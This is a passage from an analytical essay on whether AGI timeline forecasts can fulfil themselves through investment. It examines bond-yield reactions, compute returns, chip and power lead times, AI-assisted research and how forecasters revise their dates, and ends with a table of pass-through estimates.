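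Long-term yields fell around the releases, by an average of more than 0.1 percentage points for some bonds, and stayed lower for weeks. The falls were concentrated in the 17 cases where the Metaculus date moved earlier. To check whether chance could explain this, Andrews and Farboodi repeated the analysis with 5,000 sets of random dates. After they adjusted for having tested many bonds, changes as large as the real ones had about a 4% probability of arising by chance in a window of 15 trading days on either side of a release. With a 30-day window, the probability was 13%, which is too high to rule out chance.

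The fall in yields is puzzling because the simple theory predicts that good news about AI should raise them. Taken literally, the theory would mean that investors reacted to better models by expecting slower growth in consumption, or a lower chance of an extreme outcome such as extinction or unlimited abundance. Andrews and Farboodi also consider explanations in which investors become more optimistic about growth. The gains may go to wealthy people who save much of them and buy bonds, or AI may improve the government's finances and make its debt safer. Their data don't show which explanation is right. Björkegren's *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) finds that yields fell around releases of closed models, which their developers keep to themselves, but rose around releases of open ones, which anyone can download. One possible reason is that investors care as much about who will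 profit from AI as about how soon it arrives.

The study supports the idea that investors take rapid AI progress seriously, but it cannot show that forecasts influence them. A model's release can change both the Metaculus date and bond yields without either affecting the other. Yields also began to fall before many of the releases, possibly because outside experts had early access to the models. Even if a forecast did lower yields by a tenth of a percentage point, a company that borrowed $100 billion would directly save only $100 million a year in interest, which is little compared with what it spends on chips.

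### What investors would spend if they believed the models

Another clue is that actual spending is far below the optimum in one economic model. GATE, Epoch AI's model of AI automation, implies that the world should invest $25 trillion in AI immediately. The five companies spent about 1.5% of that in 2025 and plan to spend about 3% in 2026.

Investors plainly do not act on this forecast in full, but they doubt it less than the gap suggests. Epoch AI itself calls the recommendation dubious. Nobody could usefully spend $25 trillion today because chip factories and data centres take years to build, a delay that GATE largely leaves out. The ratio also compares levels of spending, whereas the pass-through depends on how much spending changes when forecasts change. Investors could spend only 3% of the optimum and still raise their spending sharply each time a forecast shortened.

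Epoch AI's explanation for the gap is that returns are too uncertain for an investor to sensibly multiply spending by a thousand on the strength of a forecast. It is safer to multiply it by ten, put the resulting AI systems on the market and see how much they earn before deciding whether to continue. Investors who work this way behave somewhat like people with adaptive expectations. A published timeline can still influence how much they increase spending, but whether they increase it again depends on the results. Recent increases have been large, with Microsoft's commitments for leases that had not yet begun rising from $92.7 billion in June 2025 to $196.6 billion in March 2026.

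### Whether the promise of AGI keeps the money flowing

Some critics of the industry think this gives too much weight to results. AI Now argues that claims about AGI are central to how AI companies sell themselves to investors, and that a goal which always seems close keeps money flowing into ever larger models. Belsunces Gonçalves (2025), in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, calls this "deep hype". Ordinary hype soon ends in disappointment because people can check whether the product works. A promise to transform civilisation at an unspecified time is almost impossible to check, so it can attract investment for much longer. Venture capitalists have particular reason to back such promises because they fund young companies in the hope of a few enormous successes.

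The argument explains why investors would put billions into a company with no product, which a demand forecast cannot. But Belsunces Gonçalves bases the analysis on statements and documents from AGI's promoters. These show what the promoters said to attract money, but not how much less they would have raised if they had said something else, and the pass-through depends on that difference. The theory also fits vague promises, which may never be proved wrong, better than forecasts that name a year and a measurable ability. Those can turn out wrong, and forecasters such as Kokotajlo have revised theirs in response to evidence.

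The main alternative explanation is that spending follows revenue and demonstrated ability. The evidence for this is strong for the largest companies. Besides the growth at Google Cloud, revenue at Microsoft's cloud service, Azure, rose by 48% in a year, and Hood said the company still could not meet demand. These companies would have had reason to expand even if nobody had published a predicted date for AGI.

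Revenue cannot fully explain the spending, however. Amazon, Google and Meta all spent more than they took in during the third quarter of 2026, so they were relying on future revenue. To justify that, they need a forecast of demand, and some of the demand comes from companies whose plans depend on AGI. The Wachters' estimate that Amazon will spend $285 billion in 2027 is based partly on commitments by OpenAI and Anthropic to use seven gigawatts' worth of Amazon's chips. The heads of both companies have predicted AGI within a few years, and both companies have raised large sums from investors who heard those predictions. If the investors came to expect AGI much later, OpenAI and Anthropic might struggle to pay for what they have ordered. Amazon, though it had never mentioned AGI, would then have to lower its demand forecast.

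## How much extra investment speeds up AI progress

AI developers would probably reach any given level of capability about six months sooner if they had twice as much compute as planned and enough researchers to use it. This rough figure follows from a model in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025). Doubling investment may save less time than that, because suppliers need years to build chip factories and power plants, and some of the money only raises what developers pay for scarce chips and researchers.

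### From compute to a longer time horizon

The model links compute to the length of task that AI can complete, its time horizon, in three steps.

1. A system's time horizon depends on its effective compute, which is the compute used to train it multiplied by the efficiency of its algorithms. If researchers make the algorithms twice as efficient, the effect is the same as training with twice as much compute.
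2. Algorithms become more efficient because researchers run experiments, which also take compute. As the easy improvements run out, each further one takes more experiments.
3. A developer with more compute therefore gains in two ways, through larger training runs and through better algorithms.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used only 10% of its research compute for the final training runs of its models and the rest for experiments.

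Counting everything in doublings, the model comes down to two equations:

doublings of time horizon = *h* × (doublings of training compute + doublings of algorithmic efficiency)

doublings of algorithmic efficiency = *r* × doublings of experimental compute

If a developer expands training and experiments at the same rate, they combine into one:

doublings of time horizon = *h* × (1 + *r*) × doublings of compute

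Running more experiments takes some time to improve algorithms, but Whitfill and colleagues expect most of the improvement to come within months.

According to the model, if compute grows half as fast, the time horizon also grows half as fast. This is true only if *h* stays the same as AI systems get larger. To test that, Whitfill and colleagues compared AI models within two families from 2024, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Models in the same family have nearly the same algorithms but very different amounts of training compute, so comparing them shows the effect of compute alone.

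Each of the 30 data points was for one model on one set of tests. After allowing for general differences between families and tests, a single value of *h* explained 91% of the remaining variation. Meta trained Llama models of every size on the same text, so some made better use of their compute than others. Correcting for this raised the figure to 95%. The estimate of *h* was 0.454, which means doubling the training compute lengthens the time horizon by about 37%. For *r*, Whitfill and colleagues use an earlier estimate of 0.95 for OpenAI, so doubling the experiments eventually makes algorithms nearly twice as efficient.

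The 30 data points come from only two model families, so the evidence is weaker than their number suggests. For Qwen, Whitfill and colleagues inferred time horizons from scores on other tests. The largest models also did slightly worse than they would if *h* were constant, so the returns to compute may be diminishing. Whitfill and colleagues call the evidence consistent with their theory but not decisive.

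They then apply the model to OpenAI's own projections, in which compute grows at roughly its historical rate until about 2028 and more slowly afterwards. AI would reach a one-month time horizon at 50% success in 2033, instead of 2029 if the historical rate continued. A one-month horizon at 80% success would be delayed by seven years, because more of the progress towards it falls in the slow period. Diminishing returns would lengthen the delays, for example from two years to seven for a one-week horizon at 50% success.

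### The six-month rule

The same estimates show what extra compute is worth:

0.454 × (1 + 0.95) ≈ 0.89

Each doubling of compute therefore adds about 0.89 doublings of the time horizon. OpenAI's research compute and its models' time horizon grew at nearly the same rate from 2018 to 2025, which implies a similar figure, close to 1. The time horizon doubled every seven months from 2019 to 2025, and at that rate 0.89 doublings is about six months of progress. The table shows the results for other amounts.

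| Compute compared with the plan | How much sooner a milestone arrives |
|---|---|
| 10% more | 26 days |
| 25% more | 2 months |
| 50% more | 3.6 months |
| Twice as much | 6.2 months |
| Ten times as much | 21 months |

A second doubling saves another six months but costs twice as much as the first.

Developers also have to keep adding extra compute to maintain a lead. According to Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, the world's AI computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, so chips delivered that year made up about 60% of the total. If buyers had bought 10% more chips that year, total capacity would have been 6% larger, a lead of about 16 days. If they then returned to their original plans and capacity grew 2.6-fold again, the extra chips would make up only about 2% of the total a year later, and the lead would shrink to six days. A forecast that raises investment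 for only one year therefore has very little effect on the date of a distant milestone.

The rule also assumes that the number of researchers doubles along with the compute. In an appendix, Whitfill and colleagues use an estimate that human researchers account for about two thirds of the effort behind better algorithms at OpenAI, and experimental compute for one third. If only the compute doubles, the time horizon gains 0.454 × (1 + 0.95 × 0.33), or about 0.6 doublings, which is equivalent to four months of progress instead of six.

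### What faster progress does to the rule

Most of the data behind the seven-month figure predates a speedup in AI progress. Epoch AI finds that the time horizon began to grow about 40% faster in October 2024, which would shorten a seven-month doubling time to five months. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, has risen nearly twice as fast since April 2024. *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (Epoch AI, 2026) attributes the change to reasoning models, which work through many intermediate steps before answering.

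Whether the six-month rule still holds depends on why progress sped up. If developers now get more out of each doubling of compute, so that it adds 1.24 doublings of the time horizon instead of 0.89, and the time horizon doubles every five months, an extra doubling of compute is still worth 1.24 × 5, or about six months. If progress sped up for reasons unrelated to compute, an extra doubling of compute still adds 0.89 doublings of the time horizon and is worth only 0.89 × 5, or about four and a half months.

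In the model, all progress comes from growing compute, so an extra doubling of compute puts a developer where it would otherwise have been one doubling later. At the historical rate, that saves five to six months. When something else speeds up progress, the milestone is closer anyway and extra compute brings it forward by less, even if each chip is as useful as before. If time horizons doubled every two and a half months for such reasons, an extra doubling of compute would save only about two months.

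Nobody outside the AI companies can tell which case is closer to the truth. The estimate of *h* comes from models trained mainly to predict text. Reasoning models depend much more on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and learns from the results. Cunningham and colleagues note that the relationship between compute and performance in this kind of training is largely unpublished.

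### The wait for chips and power

In 2025 Epoch AI estimated the lead time at different levels of investment in compute.

| What the developer needs | Investment in compute | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rented chips | Under $30 million | Almost none |
| Its own chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About 6 months |
| A new data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| A very large data centre or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
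| A major upgrade to a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| A new advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

Each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to the lead time. Investors who want to see results before they spend more therefore have to wait longer at each stage, and growth slows even if they remain as optimistic. At the time, OpenAI had over $15 billion worth of compute, which was growing about 2.2-fold a year. At that rate it would have reached a trillion dollars' worth around 2030, but Epoch AI expected longer lead times to delay this until about 2035.

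Epoch AI is confident about the direction of this effect but much less sure of its size, and the effect could be half as large. Companies can sometimes build far faster than usual. For example, xAI finished its Colossus data centre in 122 days, though projects of that size typically take one to two years. A government that treated AI as an emergency could shorten the wait further, and developers could apply for permits before they have the money.

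Chip factories are the hardest part to speed up. Their machines take 12 to 18 months to arrive, and engineers then need more time to install them and bring production up to standard. TSMC made one to two million of Nvidia's H100 chips in 2024, while Epoch AI thinks a $300 billion investment could require tens of millions of chips or more.

Electricity is also a constraint. AI computing worldwide draws tens of gigawatts, about as much as New York state, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Epoch AI estimates that one of the largest sites, which Amazon runs for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, has 1.1 gigawatts of power capacity and capital costs of $35 billion. Large American power plants have historically taken two to six years to build.

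Cunningham and colleagues cite a report that local opposition stopped at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026, and that developers had cancelled $85 billion worth of projects over three years. That total is small compared with the $755 billion that the five biggest spenders expect to invest in 2026 alone, so opposition has probably not delayed AI much yet.

Lead times limit how far a forecast of an early date can fulfil itself. Suppose investors become convinced at the end of 2026 by a forecast that AGI will arrive in 2029. A chip factory they order then will open in about 2031, too late to help. They can still pay for data centres, but must fill them with chips from factories that already exist or are under construction. A forecast of 2040 leaves time to build new factories and power plants, and for students to train as AI researchers. Through investment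 alone, a change in a distant forecast should therefore have a higher pass-through than an equal change in a near one.

A developer can get around the wait for a while by moving chips from serving customers to research. Epoch AI thought that the leading companies could keep increasing their training compute fivefold a year for another one or two years this way, even if their total compute grew more slowly. But a company that already uses half its chips for research can at most double its research compute this way, and doing so would leave no chips to serve customers.

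### Paying more for the same chips and people

The six-month rule is about quantities of compute, whereas a forecast changes how much money people spend. Cunningham and colleagues connect the two with a simple equation:

growth in research inputs = growth in spending − growth in input prices

For large changes, the exact calculation is a division. If developers spend 50% more and sellers raise prices by 20%, developers get 1.5 / 1.2 = 1.25 times as much compute, or 25% more. By the six-month rule, they gain about two months, compared with about three and a half at the old prices. If chipmakers cannot increase output for now, extra spending only affects which developers get the chips, so one company may speed up a great deal while the industry as a whole gains almost nothing.

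Current conditions make price rises likely. Sevilla (2026), in *Is a compute crunch coming?*, estimates that demand for tokens, the small pieces of text that AI models process, is growing much faster than the capacity to supply them. Whitfill and colleagues instead assume that computing power per dollar will keep improving as it did from 2018 to 2025, whatever happens to demand, so their model probably overstates what a sudden rise in investment could buy.

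Higher chip prices can still increase the supply of compute later, because they give chipmakers a reason to expand. Money that buys no additional compute this year may lead to a new factory that opens in five years.

For researchers, even that takes longer. Bidding up salaries, as Meta did, creates no new researchers. Still, Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that total staff at the leading companies grew two- to threefold a year from 2023 to 2025, so the companies have not simply been hiring the same people from one another. But many of these employees do no research, and the companies do not publish separate figures for researchers.

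Measuring how much of the extra spending went into higher prices would require a price index for AI research. Cunningham and colleagues found no suitable one, because computing power quickly becomes cheaper while salaries do not. They ask the companies to build and publish one.

### Whether compute growth has slowed

Epoch AI wrote in 2025 that compute growth would probably slow soon, but it has not slowed at the leading developers. According to Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, OpenAI's compute spending has been growing about threefold a year and Anthropic's fourfold. Epoch AI's forecast had started from 2.2-fold growth at OpenAI. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and other infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in the whole of 2023. The largest data centres show no slowdown either. Epoch AI reports that the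 record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

Worldwide growth in AI computing power has slowed. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023 but has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI. Total capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, but grew 2.6-fold in the latest year, according to Li.

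This only weakly supports the forecast. The year 2023 was exceptional because companies rushed to buy chips after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. Epoch AI sees some signs that growth has slowed further since 2024, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a pause before Nvidia's next generation of chips. Some suppliers can also still expand quickly. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Broadcom doubled its shipments of computing power from TPU chips, which Google designs, in a single quarter.

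The leading developers have probably grown faster than the world's supply of chips by taking a larger share of it. They can't do that forever, so the predicted slowdown may still come, but later than expected. Whitfill and colleagues based their delay from 2029 to 2033 on OpenAI's projected slowdown, which does not begin until about 2028, so nothing that happened in 2026 can confirm or refute that projection.

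Growth in raw computing power may also understate growth in useful compute. Li estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents, which carry out long tasks by themselves, grew 4.6-fold in the same year. Newer chips run agents much more efficiently than their arithmetic speed suggests. If agents are doing a growing share of AI research, the growth in this capacity may matter more than the 2.6-fold growth in raw computing power.

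### Chips or ideas

Compute can grow rapidly without being the main cause of AI progress. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report by researchers at Google DeepMind, divides the growth of effective compute into three parts. Each year, chips give about 1.5 times as much computing power per dollar, companies spend about 2.5 times as much on hardware, and algorithms become about three times as efficient. Together, these multiply effective compute by about 11 a year, or 3.5 doublings.

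If spending stayed at its current level and algorithms kept improving at the same rate, effective compute would still grow 4.5-fold a year. AI would progress at 62% of its current speed, and a seven-month doubling time for the time horizon would lengthen to 11 months. But in the model of Whitfill and colleagues, algorithms improve only as fast as experimental compute allows. With flat spending, compute would grow 1.5-fold a year instead of 3.75-fold, so AI would progress at 31% of its current speed and the doubling time would lengthen to 23 months. The effect of investment therefore depends heavily on whether better algorithms need more compute.

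Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth of capabilities in recent years. His colleague Sam McCandlish said that Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some of the most capable models in the world, with fewer than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations each, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Epoch AI estimates that the largest training run it knows of, for xAI's Grok 4, used about five times that number.

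This shows that the size of a training run is a poor guide to capability. Anthropic may still have needed as much money to make the same progress, because researchers needed compute to find the better algorithms. Kaplan calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Anthropic's compute spending quadrupled each year while most of its training runs stayed fairly small, as you would expect if experiments used much of the compute. Serving more customers would also explain some of the increase.

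Some algorithms also work well only with a lot of compute. Cunningham and colleagues describe a study that put algorithmic progress at 1.5-fold a year for small training runs and 2.5-fold for the largest ones. So if compute stopped growing, developers could not take full advantage of new ideas. But researchers may have found so many of these algorithms because they expected compute to keep growing. If they had expected it to stay scarce, they might have looked for algorithms that need less of it. Past data could therefore exaggerate how much progress would slow if investment stopped.

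Investment seems to have directly helped one Google DeepMind model, Gemini 4 Argon. It scored above the company's usual trend, which the company attributed to more compute and organisational investment, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). The company reported no significant speed-up in its progress from AI doing research. However, The News International reported the following month that the head of Google DeepMind, Koray Kavukcuoglu, considered AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains. These statements may concern different models or periods. They are also a company's explanations of its own success, so they are much weaker evidence than an experiment that varied only compute.

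### AI that does the research

METR's finding that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before is the best evidence that something other than money can speed up AI. METR spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. METR attributed most of the current speed-up to AI assistance, though other causes probably mattered more in late 2025.

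The size of the speed-up is uncertain. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing between 1.1 and 2.9 times as fast as before, depending on how it analysed the benchmarks. Including models from other companies lowered the main estimate from 2 to 1.4. Most of the tests involved tasks with clear answers, so progress on messier work may have sped up less. Readers cannot fully check METR's reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers.

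If AI can do research, companies can use money to make up for a shortage of researchers. A company with enough chips can add a thousand AI agents within a month, far faster than it could train a thousand scientists. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. In the extreme case where AI agents could fully replace additional researchers, doubling compute would also double research labour, so it would be worth the full six months even if the company hired nobody.

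Cunningham and colleagues ask when such a process could continue without more investment. They calculate that progress in capability, measured by Epoch AI's index, would speed up by itself if each additional point made research at least 15% more productive. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7. They base this threshold on estimates that a 15% increase in research productivity eventually makes algorithms about 15% more efficient, which is just enough to add another point to the index.

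They then estimate the current figure. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when AI did not clearly make engineers more productive. Anthropic engineers have since reported that AI made them four times as productive. This is a compound increase of about 9% per point, which is below the threshold.

Cunningham and colleagues think engineers probably overestimated the benefit. *My picture of the present in AI* put the speed-up of research engineering at OpenAI and Anthropic at about 1.6 times in early 2026, which would imply only 3% per point. But both figures are averages over a period when AI was rapidly becoming more useful, so the latest models could be much closer to the threshold. METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

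Below the threshold, AI research makes investment more effective. At 9% per point, each gain in capability leads to a further gain 0.6 (9/15) times as large. These further gains add up, so a gain that investors pay for eventually grows to 1 / (1 − 0.6), or 2.5, times its original size. At 3% per point, it grows to only 1.25 times its original size. The time saved does not increase in the same proportion, because AI research also speeds up the progress that would have happened without the extra money.

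Above the threshold, capability would accelerate even if developers bought no more chips. Extra investment could still help AI cross the threshold sooner, but money that a forecast attracted only after the crossing could save less time.

Several things could keep AI below the threshold or stop the acceleration soon after it began. An AI agent with a good idea still has to test it, and experiments take compute. Agents may also be good at carrying out experiments but poor at choosing which ones are worth doing. Some improvements also have a limit. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of software that uses a chip at 50% of its theoretical speed. Even a perfect AI engineer could make that software only twice as fast. If AI agents quickly make all such improvements, the companies will again be limited by experiments, chips and human judgement.

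## How AI results change forecasts, and the whole loop in numbers

In the last step of the loop, results change forecasts. People with adaptive expectations adjust their forecasts by a share θ of each error. Nobody can yet measure the error in a forecast of AGI's date, so forecasters have to learn from the speed of progress towards it. An adaptive AI forecaster who expected one speed and saw another will now expect a speed in between.

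### How forecasts have moved

The biggest recorded jump in AI researchers' forecasts came between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, when their median date for machines outperforming humans at every task moved 13 years earlier. Their date for the full automation of labour moved 48 years earlier, from 2164 to 2116, according to Sarma and colleagues. Between 2016 and 2022, the median for outperforming humans had moved by only about a year. The obvious explanation for the jump is ChatGPT, which OpenAI released between the last two surveys. Someone with a steady θ would have changed their forecast a little after each advance, but the researchers barely changed theirs for six years and then changed them all at once. The surveys did not follow a fixed group of people, so part of the change may come from who answered.

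The Forecasting Research Institute asked the same people twice, nine months apart, how much AI would matter by 2040. On its scale, 8 is a technology of the century, like electricity, and 9 is a technology of the millennium, like agriculture. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. But about 15% of participants raised their rating by more than a point and 11% lowered theirs by as much, so people who had watched the same nine months of AI progress disagreed about which way to revise.

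Well-known forecasters have more often changed their dates in the same direction. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines 2023 2026*, by the company FutureSearch, tracks a group of them and finds that in 2023 and 2024 most moved their dates earlier. In 2025 only Todd did, while several others moved theirs later. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, said that year that AGI was a decade away. Everyone in the group who changed their date between January and April 2026 moved it earlier.

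Forecasts by volunteers on Metaculus followed the same path. Early in 2025, their median answer to the question *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) was April 2030. By February 2026 the median was 2033, according to 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, but by July it was November 2030, close to where it had been eighteen months earlier.

The AI Futures Project publishes its forecast dates with the reasons for them. The table shows two of its forecasters' median dates for when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software.

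| Published | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| Before April 2026 | late 2029 | early 2032 |
| April 2026 | mid 2028 | mid 2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

In April the AI Futures Project gave four reasons for changing its forecasts. METR had issued a new version of its time-horizon test, and three new models had been tested on it. Kokotajlo now thought that the time horizon was doubling every 4 months instead of every 5.5. He also lowered the 80% time horizon he thought AI would need from three years to one, because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. If the time horizon keeps doubling every four months, that lower requirement on its own brings the forecast date forward by just over six months.

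In November, Lifland and colleagues brought their date for a superhuman AI researcher forward to 2027 and gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. They calculated from METR's report on Anthropic that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November.

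### Signs of adaptive behaviour

Todd's description of his own forecasting fits the adaptive rule almost exactly. In early 2025 he could not tell whether the faster trend since 2024 would last or give way to the older, slower one, and his forecasts were often halfway between the two, which amounts to a θ of 0.5. He expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026. It had already reached 40% by the end of 2025, and it reached 94% by September 2026. He says he corrected the mistake around the end of 2025 and forecast more accurately afterwards.

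The Forecasting Research Institute's panel was slower to accept the new trend. When its spring survey opened, the longest 80% time horizon was 1.5 hours. The median expert predicted 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, which implies the old doubling time of about seven months, even though progress had been faster since late 2024. The median expert then expected the horizon to take until 2030 to reach eight hours, a much slower pace of little more than one doubling in at least three years. The experts may have had reasons to expect a slowdown, such as a shortage of chips.

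If the old and new trends seem equally likely, it is reasonable to forecast something in between. Adaptive and rational forecasters differ only after a long run of surprises in the same direction, which the rational forecaster learns to expect. FutureSearch's test is that somebody who responds perfectly to evidence should never be able to predict the direction of their next revision.

The record on that test is mixed. Todd's comparison found that forecasts mostly underestimated the pace of progress for 18 months. But Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median forecast was mostly right on benchmarks related to AI research. The reversals also count against a simple adaptive story, because anyone who noticed in 2024 that forecasts kept getting earlier, and expected that to continue, would have been wrong in 2025.

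Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) explains why one of the forecasters who changed to later dates that year did so. Its author had thought unusually fast progress in 2025 quite likely. That progress had not happened, so full automation of AI research before 2028 now looked less likely. The author saw a reasonable case that the same evidence made automation by 2033 more likely, because it made the existing trend look more dependable, but did not think this outweighed the disappointing pace. A forecaster who only corrected a fixed share of each error would not weigh two opposite lessons from the same evidence in this way.

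Reactions to METR's report were harder to defend as careful updating. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, thinks many people were correcting an earlier failure to update, since Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing their own acceleration for months. He also worries that some have now updated too far. If he is right on both counts, forecasters had a θ close to 0 for much of 2026 and above 1 in November. A value of 0.5 is reasonable for calculations, but the evidence for it is little more than Todd's account of himself.

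### What a trend leaves out

How forecasters interpret good results matters as much as how quickly they react. They can extend a trend by measuring how fast capability has grown and assuming that rate will continue. Or they can update a causal model by asking what produced the growth and whether those causes will continue. The difference matters to this loop because the trend includes whatever progress investors paid for.

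Suppose a false forecast persuades investors to give developers 50% more compute than planned, and that all of it arrives within a year.

1. In a normal year the time horizon doubles about 1.7 times. By the six-month rule, the extra compute adds about half a doubling.
2. The time horizon therefore appears to be doubling every 5.4 months instead of every seven.
3. Compute then stays 50% above the original plan, growing at its usual rate, and the time horizon goes back to doubling every seven months.
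4. A milestone eight doublings away will take 56 months to reach. Someone who extends the last year's pace will expect it in 43.

The extrapolator's new forecast is 13 months too early. An error of about a year in the first forecast has led to a similar error in this one, although the extra compute saved less than four months. Using a longer record reduces the error. An extrapolator who averaged over six years, including the unusual one, would be less than three months too early, and one who knew about the extra compute could subtract its effect and make no error.

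Something like this may have happened with METR's report. METR was confident that training compute had not caused Anthropic's acceleration, but Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, points out that METR did not rule out the compute used for experiments. He cites a model in which doubling the usual experimental compute makes progress 1.24 times as fast, with no change in how much AI helps. Anthropic had good reason to buy more, because experiments are worth more when researchers are more productive. Tadepalli expects experimental compute to explain about as much of the acceleration as AI assistance does. If he is right, anyone who attributes nearly all of the acceleration to AI is projecting forward a speed-up that came partly from extra compute, and that part would fade if Anthropic stopped adding compute at an unusual rate.

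A causal model can still make this mistake. Lifland and colleagues ran theirs many times and kept only the runs in which AI was speeding up progress 1.7-fold by November 2026. The median date for a superhuman AI researcher in those runs was February 2027. If some of the 1.7-fold speed-up was really due to compute, the model's forecast contains the same error. The date also depends heavily on how the speed-up grew over time. It moved later when they also required the runs to match an estimate of 1.2-fold for May.

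Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* reports that, on programming tasks that are easy and cheap to check, AI could handle work about 20 times as long as it could on METR's usual tasks. The author had expected a factor of about four. The result meant that AI could be useful to researchers at a lower level of general ability than expected, so the author revised that causal view and raised the forecast for that year's progress. Causal reasoning can still produce a date that is wrong by decades. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* credits Cotra's 2020 model with predicting that more compute would bring the AI boom, but the model's date in the 2050s no longer seems plausible.

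Forecasters may also be watching the wrong results. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons extrapolated from benchmarks with data on how AI performs in real work at OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Households that misjudge inflation find out when they shop, but an AI forecaster can predict every benchmark result correctly and still be years wrong about when AI will take over people's work.

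### Whether the models let investment respond

If forecasts affect investment, a complete model should let investment depend on the forecast. In the most prominent models, investment instead follows a path set in advance, which is the same whether the forecast is 2028 or 2038. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that AI had progressed at about 65% of the pace in their scenario. At that pace, the leap from automated coding to superintelligence would come between late 2027 and mid 2029. They expected it to take longer because they thought that training compute and the number of human researchers would grow more slowly in future. The AI Futures Project likewise told a reader that it projects slower growth in both the further ahead it looks.

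Epoch AI's GATE is a partial exception, because its level of investment depends on what AI is likely to achieve. But it calculates how much investors ought to spend, and a published forecast date doesn't affect the result.

Treating investment as given does little harm if the pass-through is close to 0. If it is 0.3, a forecaster who learns of a real breakthrough will underestimate its effect, because the forecaster's model leaves out the investment the breakthrough attracts. Sarma and colleagues recommend that forecasters publish conditional forecasts, with separate dates for different levels of investment. Readers could then see how much a forecast depends on investment, and researchers could check the forecast against what investors did.

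In August Lifland and colleagues also began to use AI companies' revenue as one of three ways to predict when coding will be automated. Revenue may well be a good indicator, but it also attracts investment directly. When revenue grows, the predicted dates move earlier and investment rises, even if no investor has read the forecasts.

### The whole loop in numbers

Suppose everyone moves their forecast for AGI 12 months earlier for no good reason. The pass-through is the number of months by which AGI arrives earlier as a result, divided by 12. Nobody has measured how much investors would react, so the first column of the table is an assumption. The six-month rule gives the second column, and the other columns are calculated. The fourth uses the persistence factor from the inflation example, 1 − θ(1 − *g*), with θ = 0.5.

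| Extra compute (assumed) | AGI arrives earlier by | Pass-through, *g* | Error removed per round | A real 12-month speed-up becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 2.0 months | 0.17 | 42% | 14 months |
| 50% | 3.6 months | 0.30 | 35% | 17 months |
| 100% | 6.2 months | 0.52 | 24% | 25 months |
| 280% | 12 months | 1 | none | no limit |

In the 50% row, the false forecast is 12 months early, and the extra compute brings the actual date forward by 3.6 months. Forecasters then correct half of the remaining 8.4-month error, which leaves their forecast 7.8 months ahead of the original date. Investors scale back accordingly, and the next two rounds reduce the gap to about five months and then just over three. The mistake has a real effect, but it fades, as a surge in inflation does when the central bank's target anchors part of each price rise.

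A true discovery has a larger and more lasting effect. If a new training method would bring AGI forward by 12 months on its own, and forecasters and investors respond fully, AGI would arrive 12 / (1 − 0.3), or about 17, months sooner. A straight line cannot describe very strong responses for long, as the last two rows show. To turn 12 months into 25, investors would have to supply more than four times the planned compute, and if the pass-through were 1, no amount of compute would be enough.

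To fulfil itself completely, a forecast would have to attract about 3.8 times the planned compute. Even raising the world's AI computing capacity by half in a year would take roughly 80% more new chips, because about 60% of the capacity in mid-2026 had arrived within the previous year. The five largest spenders would need about $600 billion more to expand their 2026 budgets by that proportion. They showed no sign of making cuts on anything like that scale when Kokotajlo moved his date back by three years.

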